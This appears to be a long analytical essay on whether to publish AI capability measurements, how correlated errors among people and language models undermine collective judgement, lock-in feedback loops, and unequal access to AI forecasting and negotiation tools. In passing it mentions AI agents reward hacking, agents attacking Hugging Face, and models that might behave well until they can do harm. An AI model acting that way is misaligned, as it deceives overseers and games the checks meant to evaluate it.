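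People who worry about AI disagree about whether keeping a method like chain of thought quiet would have helped. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI company Conjecture, argues that for a few years hardly anyone knew about chain of thought outside a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon*, and that this ignorance drastically slowed progress. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded the organisation that METR later split off from, doubts this. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he writes that several people discovered the method independently within two months of OpenAI's release of GPT-3. He thinks it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't work very well yet.

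Later events fit Christiano's explanation better. The method was common knowledge in the field by 2022, but o1 didn't appear until late 2024. Developers needed stronger models and better training far more than they needed the idea.

### What lost time would cost

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers the objection that its programme could bring dangerous AI sooner. Some tools, such as those for automated negotiation, are peripheral to AI progress. They can speed up the arrival of powerful AI by adding to excitement and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so a well-chosen tool's other effects will very likely matter more.

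Other tools are closer to the centre of AI research. For example, software that automates research in one field may help to automate it in another. For such tools, Forethought would compare the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. It doesn't give a single answer, because people disagree about how bad it would be for AI to come sooner. But it argues that, however bad that would be, some tools would probably be worth the lost time in some circumstances. It also expects the downside of going without them to grow as AI shapes more of what happens in the world.

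The point about talent is weaker than it looks, because a tool delays powerful AI only if its builders would otherwise have been making AI more capable. Forethought hopes to recruit many of them from people who already work on risks to humanity's survival. Most of those recruits would otherwise have worked on safety or policy, so their move wouldn't slow AI down and would leave fewer people doing that work.

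A central tool is worth having if it reduces risk by more than the lost preparation time increases it. Suppose a tool would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.3 points. The tool breaks even if it brings powerful AI forward by 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7 months. If it brings AI forward by a week, it adds only about 0.07 points of risk and is clearly worth having. If it brings AI forward by three months, it adds 0.9 points and does more harm than good. Someone who thought a lost month added only 0.05 points would accept a loss of up to ten months.

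These figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale. To bring AI forward by 1.7 months, a single tool would have to contribute as much progress as the whole field makes in that time. Very few forecasting or fact-checking tools could do that, but software that automated a large part of AI research could.

The sum also assumes that time lost now never comes back, but Christiano thinks some of it does. In a 2023 reply to Conjecture's essay, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Progress depends on making chips, training new researchers and building products, and none of these would speed up by a full year just because AI looked better. Early improvements also leave fewer easy ones for later.

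Christiano makes a similar estimate for AI agents, which in 2023 received far less investment than large models. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thinks a day close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because safety researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will pay more attention.

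The table applies this reasoning to the invented tool and shows the largest early speed-up the tool could cause without doing more harm than good.

| Share of the lost time that comes back | If later time is worth the same as time now | If later time is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |
| A quarter | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Half | 3.3 months | No limit |
| Nine-tenths | 16.7 months | No limit |

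Christiano guessed that half of the time lost to a speed-up would be regained, and that this time would be worth twice as much, so the speed-up would do no net harm. If nine-tenths of the time were regained and worth twice as much, speeding AI up would make the world safer. Christiano himself thought that faster investment in AI was probably harmful, but much less harmful than many people feared.

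Christiano's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It works best for neglected kinds of research, where easy improvements remain. He points out that speeding up everything by a day must bring powerful AI forward by exactly a day, so if speeding up neglected areas makes later progress slower, speeding up heavily funded ones must make it faster. AI agents are no longer neglected. He hoped to gain time in a later period, when it would be more valuable, but that period may already have begun, in which case losing a month now would be a serious loss.

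He also believed that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because people can read the steps they take. He thought they might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face have since tried to cheat in this way.

Conjecture claims the opposite, that small early gains compound into much larger ones. A commenter on the essay replied that this is false if progress is exponential. If time horizons double every seven months and a new method raises them by 10%, every later milestone arrives about a month sooner, whether the method appears this year or five years from now.

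Early gains matter more than later ones if AI's growth rate rises as AI improves. In a simple model where the growth rate is proportional to AI's ability, progress becomes infinitely fast on some future date. A 10% gain in ability two years before that date brings it forward by about 2.2 months, compared with about half a month for the same gain six months before. The shorter doubling times that METR reported in 2026 look more like this model than like steady exponential growth, so Conjecture's worry deserves more weight than its critics gave it in 2023.

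### Deciding what to publish

People who measure something about AI must decide whether to publish the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm directly or help someone to cause it.

Bostrom's paper describes many kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something they could have found but might have overlooked. In AI, the code for a better agent would be a data hazard, and the news that a certain training method works would be an idea hazard. METR's graph is mainly an attention hazard, because AI companies can run similar tests themselves.

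Christiano argues for publishing measurements of AI capabilities. He reasons that the people advancing AI fastest already have a good sense of what their models can do, so outsiders learn the most from a published test. He adds that many developers are already spending as fast as they usefully can, whereas governments and company leaders often won't act on a danger until the evidence is clear. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote this at the request of the evaluation team that became METR, which he had encouraged from the start.

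The team was more cautious at first. When it described its 2023 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. METR still keeps many of its tasks private and doesn't publish a ranking of companies. The public loses very little from these precautions, since a minister or a journalist needs to know what AI can do but not how to build a better agent.

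Deciding whether to publish is harder when several groups hold the same information. If any one of them can publish it, the outcome depends on the group most optimistic about publishing, and that group is more likely than the others to be mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five careful groups have the same result, which would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. With ten groups it is 89%.

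One remedy is for the groups to publish only if most of them agree, since the chance that at least three of the five make the mistake is only about 6%. Giving every group a veto would be even safer when the information is harmful, but it would also block too much useful information. If each group had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful result, the chance that at least one of them blocked it would be 67%.

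Open Philanthropy tried something close to a vote before it launched its benchmark grants in 2023. It asked 47 experienced people who worked on reducing extreme risks from AI whether the grants would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. This is reasonable evidence that the funder's opinion wasn't unusual. But the official who wanted to make the grants chose whom to ask, and the answers weren't anonymous, so people who hoped for funding had a reason to answer favorably. Many of them also knew each other and had read the same arguments, so their mistakes are less independent than those in the example.

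AI companies publish high scores to attract customers, and a vote among careful people doesn't bind them. When a company will announce its results anyway, an independent group adds little risk by publishing its own, and may calm the excitement. After OpenAI announced that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch tested the released version and found that it solved about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and of the problem set, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have expected too much from the released model.

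## How a shared view can be confidently wrong and hard to reverse

In the earlier example, a vote among five careful groups goes wrong only about 6% of the time because their mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed analysis, they would be right or wrong together, and the vote would go wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single group. Correlated error, where many judges make the same mistakes together, weakens almost every way of combining opinions. Better communication can increase it, because people who share information also share any errors in it.

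### When more opinions stop helping

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose n judges all have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The judges' average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The ρ in this formula is the part of the error that everyone shares, which averaging never reduces. The rest shrinks as the group grows. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

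| Correlation between errors (ρ) | What 10 judges are worth | What 100 judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, 100 judges are only about as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and adding a million more would hardly help. The correlation does most harm when people don't know about it and treat 100 matching opinions as 100 independent pieces of evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American forecasting hub combined predictions from 28 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the errors of similar models often had correlations above 0.95, so the hub had only a few distinct families of forecasts.

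A shared source can make each person's estimate more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people make independent estimates with equally large errors. Each then consults the same adviser, who is as accurate as they are, and takes the midpoint between the adviser's estimate and their own. Each person's expected squared error falls by half. But all 100 answers now share the adviser's error, so the expected squared error of the group's average is about 25 times what it was. The average gets no worse only if the adviser's typical error is at most about a sixth of each person's original error.

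This example assumes people's own errors cancel out. If they all start with the same wrong idea, averaging can't correct it, but a good adviser can.

### Seeing other people's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Among those who saw others' guesses, estimates became more alike, but the group's error did not shrink. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. These students nevertheless became more confident.

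Other experiments found that influence can make groups more accurate. Becker and Brackbill showed that influence reliably does so in networks where nobody has much more of it than anyone else. This happens because people who are nearly right tend to revise their answers less, so the others move towards them. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found the same pattern among clinicians who shared their diagnostic assessments.

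*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the disagreement. It reanalyses data from 2,885 participants in four experiments, including Lorenz's. When a few first guesses are far too high, as they were in most of the tasks, they distort a simple average, and a group can do better if some members have extra influence. Equal influence works better when the first guesses are spread more evenly.

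Lorenz's experiment is therefore weak evidence that communication makes groups less accurate in general, but better evidence that it can make them overconfident. The students had copied each other and could easily mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

### Research communities that agree too early

Researchers can also stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of connected colleagues. If everyone gives up on the new method after unlucky early results, nobody produces more evidence about it. Zollman found that fully connected communities reached agreement faster,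 but more often agreed on the worse method.

Suppose ten labs each test a new drug that is better than the old one, and each lab's first trial has a 40% chance of making the new drug look worse. If the labs don't share results, the chance that all ten give up is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. If they pool their data, the combined result is more reliable than any single trial, but it still has about a 21% chance of being wrong, in which case all ten labs give up. Pooling roughly halves the risk that a particular lab is misled, but makes it about 2,000 times as likely that nobody continues.

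Zollman's example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s. They were right and later won a Nobel Prize.

Later work showed that Zollman's result is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a wider range of settings and found that connections do harm mainly on hard problems, where the community is small, each experiment gives little data, or the methods are almost equally good. On easier problems, connected communities are just as reliable and also faster. Frey and Šešelja changed more of the model's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on which assumptions they used.

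Research on controlling advanced AI resembles the hard cases, since the field is fairly small and its experiments are difficult to interpret. But Zollman's isolated communities take longer to agree, and researchers may not have much time. Sharing results quickly and paying a few teams to keep working on unpopular approaches would make more sense than withholding results.

### Relying too much on public information

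Even people who interpret every piece of evidence correctly may rely too much on what everyone has seen. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person in their model sees a private clue and a public clue about the truth, and wants both to be right and to match what others do. The public clue is a better guide to what others will do, so everyone gives it more weight than its accuracy deserves. In the model, anyone who gains by matching others gains at someone else's expense, so society benefits only when people's choices are closer to the truth.

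Let α be the precision of the public clue and β the precision of each private one, where precision means 1 divided by the expected squared error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching others. Making the public clue slightly more precise leaves society worse off when

α < β(1 − r)(2r − 1)

This can happen only if r is above 1/2, so people must care more about matching others than about being right. The economist Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that this condition is hard to meet. The right side is at most β/8, when r is 3/4, so private information must be more than eight times as precise as public information before a small improvement in public information does harm. Svensson also showed that a public clue at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none. The table shows what happens when r is 3/4. The errors would be larger if people cared more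 about matching others.

| Precision of the public clue compared with a private one | Average squared error compared with having no public clue |
|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 28% higher |
| One-eighth | 33% higher |
| Half | The same |
| Equal | 32% lower |

Svensson's reply is convincing for most public forecasts of AI. Few ministers or journalists have private information about AI that is even as precise as a good public forecast, let alone eight times as precise. Employees of the leading companies might have such information, so a famous but poor forecast could make their decisions worse if they cared a lot about acting in line with their colleagues. That risk is a reason to improve public forecasts or state their uncertainty clearly, but rarely a reason to withhold them.

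### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI could make people's errors much more correlated than conversation does, because hundreds of millions of people can consult the same few models. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, most of which had ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so progress in AI may not make their errors more independent.

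Some wrong answers are tempting, and people might often choose the same ones. A majority vote still fails when most voters do so. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

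Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and some unanimous "mistakes" may be marking errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six cases in which four models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and found that the answer was right in two of them.

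The evidence closest to policy questions comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three models together would be worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro's method exaggerates the problem, because shared ignorance also makes errors correlate. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question have identical errors.

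More recent forecasting tests show that some differences between models remain and are valuable. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it from the best team reduced accuracy far more than removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because those two made very similar predictions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that a weighted combination of 15 models was more accurate than any of them alone, though a prediction market of human traders was still considerably more accurate.

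It may be possible to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar the patterns in 38 models' writing were by testing how much space a compression program saved when it stored their texts together. The pairs of models with the least similar patterns shared about half as many excess mistakes as the pairs with the most similar patterns. Someone who asks three models the same question should therefore care more about whether they tend to fail on different questions than about who made them.

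### Narrower ideas among the people who use AI

Experiments show that people who use AI also produce more similar work. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues asked people to explain strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one, or to write very short stories. AI help improved the average quality of the answers, but the more people used it, the less varied the answers became. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer. People working alone suggested explanations such as aliens draining the stars' energy or a cloud blocking the view, while three of the AI's example answers involved dark matter.

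The size of this effect varies. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which found that AI use had a small but statistically significant narrowing effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticises a well-known claim that models' answers to creative questions converge on a few ideas. It shows that the usual measure rates answers to the same question as similar even when they express different ideas, and that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. But when the researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river.

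Science also shows signs of narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and associated AI use with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. AI-assisted work tended to move towards subjects with plenty of data. The study covers several generations of AI, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in particular, and researchers in data-rich fields may simply have had more reason to adopt AI.

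A narrower range of stories or research topics does not prove that people hold the same false beliefs. Spiro ran a more direct test, checking whether Metaculus forecasts moved towards language models' answers after ChatGPT appeared. They did, but Spiro found that the forecasts' growing accuracy could explain the movement. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than most people, so they have less reason to copy a chatbot.

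### Why a shared mistake can last

A shared mistake may still be easy to correct. Lock-in happens when a belief becomes very hard to reverse even though evidence has turned against it. AI could contribute to lock-in if models learn from people who have learned from models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes AI systems that write news reports, which other AI systems then read and repeat. Developers can keep AI-written text out of training data, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that people's own writing still isn't independent if AI has already influenced what they think.

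*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with one AI system and many users trying to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each user gets new evidence and learns the AI's opinion. The AI then updates its opinion from the users' opinions. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier evidence again when it comes back to them through the AI.

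Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence is multiplied each time it travels from the users to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, old evidence fades and new evidence eventually corrects any mistake. If it is 1.1, evidence from the first round counts about 117 times as much after 50 round trips. New observations can't outweigh it, so the group becomes more and more certain of whatever its early evidence happened to suggest.

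Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users it holds whenever both weights are above 0.1. But that depends on the AI giving its users more total weight as their number grows. If the AI treated 100 users as one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Real users can also check facts elsewhere, and developers can train models on evidence that doesn't come from users' opinions.

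They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with different opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. Each consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can create agreement, but the simulated people received no new evidence, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would have changed their minds. Their instructions also told them how much to trust the authority.

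The study's real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. After each of the three model updates they could study, the trend turned downwards, as they had predicted. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

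Qiu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and don't know what caused the falls. People may have used a new version for different things, and people who ask about fewer topics may still disagree about them. The results give some support to the idea that chatbots narrow their users' thinking, but they don't show that anyone has become locked in to a false belief.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) concludes more firmly that feedback loops between people and AI already make ideas more alike. The experiments on creative work show that AI influences people, but there is much less evidence for the full loop, in which later models learn from those people and influence them again.

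A tool's good record can also make its mistakes harder to correct. AI forecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months. Someone who has seen one do well on elections and interest rates may also trust it about superintelligence, where AI is probably weaker because it gets no quick feedback. A better rival can show its advantage by scoring higher on elections, but not on a question that nobody can score for ten years, so people will tend to stay with the forecaster they know.

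Careers give people another reason to defend an established view. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The scientists' former collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more, often drawing on different ideas. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Policies can also give people a stake in an established view. If a government bases its safety rules on one theory of how AI goes wrong, companies will hire specialists and build tests to satisfy those rules, and many people will lose something if the theory turns out to be wrong.

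### Forethought's argument that reasoning reinforces itself

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that good reasoning also builds on itself. The better people's tools and information are, the more easily they can recognise what would improve their reasoning further. It gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement, and cults that cut their members off from doubting relatives as an example of decline. AI adds new feedback loops, because accurate or inaccurate output can end up in the training data of later models, and early products shape what customers expect from later ones.

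Forethought also describes forces that push the other way. Deceiving people takes effort and provokes opposition, and people who lose trust in one source look for others. Forethought expects AI to weaken these forces by making deception easier and by changing things faster than people can adapt. It concludes that society's reasoning could fairly easily become much better or much worse than it has ever been, so early choices matter a great deal.

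The argument depends on how strong the loops are, which Forethought doesn't estimate. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total gain is twice the first improvement, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Early choices matter far more if each improvement leads to one at least as large, and Forethought's historical examples don't show which case applies to AI. A self-reinforcing loop is also as much a reason to build good tools early as to worry about bad ones. But it does make it important to find a tool's main flaws before it spreads, because once in use the tool could influence how people judge its successors.

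### Questions that events answer late

People can tell by tomorrow evening whether a weather forecast for tomorrow was wrong, but some of the most important questions about AI take much longer to answer or are never answered.

One such question is whether alignment methods work. Researchers can test them on today's models, but they most need to know whether the methods will work on much more capable models, which may behave well until they have a real opportunity to do harm. Shared mistakes become especially dangerous if developers use AI to review safety research. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of serious flaws will get past all three. If half of each reviewer's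 misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5% will.

Forecasts of how soon dangerous AI will arrive get more feedback, because AI systems pass visible milestones. For example, the forecasters who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Problem learned within months that they had underestimated AI progress. They may not get a chance to correct the same mistake about the last step, from very useful AI to AI that people can't control. Overestimates can last longer, since someone who wrongly expects disaster within three years can keep moving the date.

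It may never be clear whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer. Developers can train a chatbot to deny having feelings, to claim them or to say that it is unsure, so its statements are poor evidence of whether it has any. These statements may still influence users, whose opinions can enter the training data of later models. This is the closest real case to Qiu and colleagues' simulation, in which opinions circulated without new evidence. A false consensus could do great harm by allowing people to mistreat billions of beings or by leading them to make large sacrifices for machines that feel nothing.

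### Whether the tools preserve calibration and dissent

Ideal reasoning should reduce confident mistakes, since they are failures of reasoning. A well-calibrated person, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, wouldn't treat 100 correlated opinions as 100 separate pieces of evidence. A group that reasoned well would also keep some people working on the minority view. But people will be using particular products, which may fall short of this ideal.

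Good calibration in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. To match superforecasters on ordinary events, AI forecasters must give probabilities that are at least roughly right. But *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found that when one of OpenAI's models estimated its chances of solving various mathematical conjectures, its estimates ranked the problems usefully but were badly wrong as probabilities. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match answers to the ages of the people who had written them. Three did about as well as chance or worse, while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. Published track records help users notice such problems, but only on questions that someone can score.

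Models may also give up a correct minority view too easily. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models by telling them that an expert favoured a particular answer, which was in fact wrong. On questions they had answered correctly without the expert's opinion, they switched to the expert's answer 37% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Deferring to experts is often sensible, and accuracy rose when the expert was right, but a model that defers this readily will be little use for finding an expert's mistakes.

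People could also become worse at dissenting. In the randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. Someone who can't work through a problem alone will struggle to show that the AI's answer is wrong.

The design of an AI tool can make a large difference to how varied people's ideas are. Nguyen and colleagues found that people's answers stayed more varied when the AI drew on several models and let users work on ideas with it step by step. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people ended up with more varied ideas than they had started with when the AI asked questions instead of making suggestions. Schaeffer and colleagues made models' answers more varied just by changing the instructions.

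These features are unlikely to spread by themselves, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. In the example of the 100 people and their adviser, each person got a better answer by consulting the adviser, and nobody had a personal reason to protect the group's average. A simple remedy is for people to record their own estimates before they see the AI's. Each person can still use the improved answer, while the group averages the original estimates.

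Dissent in research costs more, because someone has to fund work that most experts expect to fail. The ten labs in the drug example could agree that one would keep testing the new drug regardless of the pooled results. That would take a tenth of their effort, and the lab would probably find out eventually that the other nine had been wrong to give up.

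## Who gains when reasoning tools are unequally shared

Better reasoning tools can leave some people worse off even when they improve everyone's foresight, because many decisions are contests. Suppose a company and a town are arguing over $100 million, and each side's expected share equals its share of their combined foresight. They start with equal foresight, so each expects $50 million. A new tool then doubles the town's foresight and multiplies the company's by six. The town now has only a quarter of the combined foresight, so it expects $25 million. Better decisions might also increase the total, but it would have to double for the town to expect $50 million again.

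Unequal reasoning tools matter most when people compete, as in bargaining, lawsuits, elections and struggles for power. When people aren't competing, one person's better tool doesn't set others back. A farmer with a better frost warning, for example, can save the same crop whether or not a richer neighbour has an even better one. Losing a bargain mostly moves money from one side to the other, but much more is at stake if the winner of a contest can escape the laws and elections that restrain it.

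In February 2026, Forethought called its proposed forecasting and analysis tools "double-edged swords" that could empower "unsavoury actors" as much as society at large, or more. It tentatively thought the tools would do good overall, and that this was most likely if many people had them. But it worried that people might use them to scheme for their own benefit at the world's expense. It also worried that if more computing power kept improving foresight, those who could afford the most might outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else.

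In its sketches of coordination tools, Forethought warns that confidential versions could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. It still favours speeding up the development of some versions, partly because they could help the rest of society organise against such groups.

### What more computing power buys

Customers of the same forecasting service can get forecasts of very different accuracy, depending on how much they spend. Suppose a household spends $8 on a question and a government spends $8,000. If every tenfold rise in spending cut the typical error by a fifth, the government's typical error would be 0.8³, or about 51%, of the household's. If extra spending stopped helping after the first tenfold rise, the government's error would be 80% of the household's.

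In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord of Oxford University compared access to the best AI with Coca-Cola, which is the same for the president as for anyone else. Ord thinks this equal access ended when OpenAI introduced a subscription that cost ten times as much. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds that much depends on whether companies use their extra computing power to answer customers, which favours rich customers, or to train models internally, which favours the companies themselves.

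The evidence that spending more improves forecasts is mixed. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents one day at a time and asked them to forecast 330 events. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 became more accurate at higher reasoning effort settings, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it. Repeated searching had a clearer benefit. When GPT 5.5 could search the news repeatedly on the day before each event, it got 31% of the answers right, about twice as many as with a single search.

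Adding more forecasters can make a team less accurate. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus contest where the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, found that none demonstrably beat the market prices they could see, and 442 did worse. Anyone can read a public market's prices, so money buys little advantage on these questions.

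But public markets cover few of the questions a planner cares about, such as how a particular rival would respond to an offer. Planning also takes many more forecasts. Alexander paid $8 for a single five-minute AI forecast. He suggests that an AI could find out what an action would cause by forecasting every combination of the other things that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so at $8 each, examining one plan would cost about $8,200 and examining 50 would cost about $410,000. A government could easily afford that, but a local newspaper couldn't. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

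Cheap forecasts still help people who previously had none, since a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *Agentic Inequality* distinguishes between whether people have AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many each person can run. If everyone had the same product, their agents would be equally good, but some people could run thousands at once and others only one.

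### Companies and governments with private data

The company might value the town's land at $50 million, while the town would sell for anything above $10 million. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $30 million. But if the company has records of its talks with hundreds of other towns, and enough computing power to simulate this town's council, it may work out the town's limit and pay only $12 million. The sale still goes ahead, but the town gets $18 million less.

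Forethought hopes that automated open-source intelligence (OSINT) would narrow the gap between the public and the large organisations and intelligence agencies that already know more, because much of what the public misses is in open sources. But Forethought expects people with private information to keep a big advantage, particularly where the most important facts are well hidden. The tools would also give organisations more reason to be selective about what they reveal. Forethought guesses that the benefits would still outweigh the harms, but isn't confident.

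Experiments with AI negotiators show that the better agent often wins. Anthropic ran a classified-ads market for its staff that included a hidden test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

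People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with the weaker model. Opus also sold identical items for $3.64 more, about a sixth of the average price in the real market. Those with the weaker model didn't always notice that they were doing worse, so they had little reason to complain or switch.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents can lose significant amounts of money to users of stronger ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested AI agents on supply-chain deals. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts worse than no deal.

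Private information helped negotiators less than skill did. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI negotiators that knew the other side's priorities understood those priorities well but didn't reliably get better deals. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's score rose by 0.07 and the seller's fell slightly. Some of the agents seem to have used what they knew to accommodate the other side. A company that trained its own agent to exploit such knowledge might get very different results, so the finding should reassure the town only a little.

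Powerful forecasters can also try to make their predictions come true. Harford does not find the prospect of very accurate forecasts reassuring, because the world's most powerful companies control the systems that produce them.

### Cartels and coups

Cartels often break down because their members cheat. Suppose four firms agree to keep prices high. A firm that secretly undercuts the others earns an extra $1 million a month until they notice, and then loses $1 million a month for a year while they punish it. Cheating is profitable if the others take more than a year to notice. If an AI auditor could check every firm's sales and report a violation within a month, the cheating firm would gain $1 million and lose $12 million. Quick detection also helps AI companies keep to an agreed pace of development, so a tool that supports only good agreements is hard to build.

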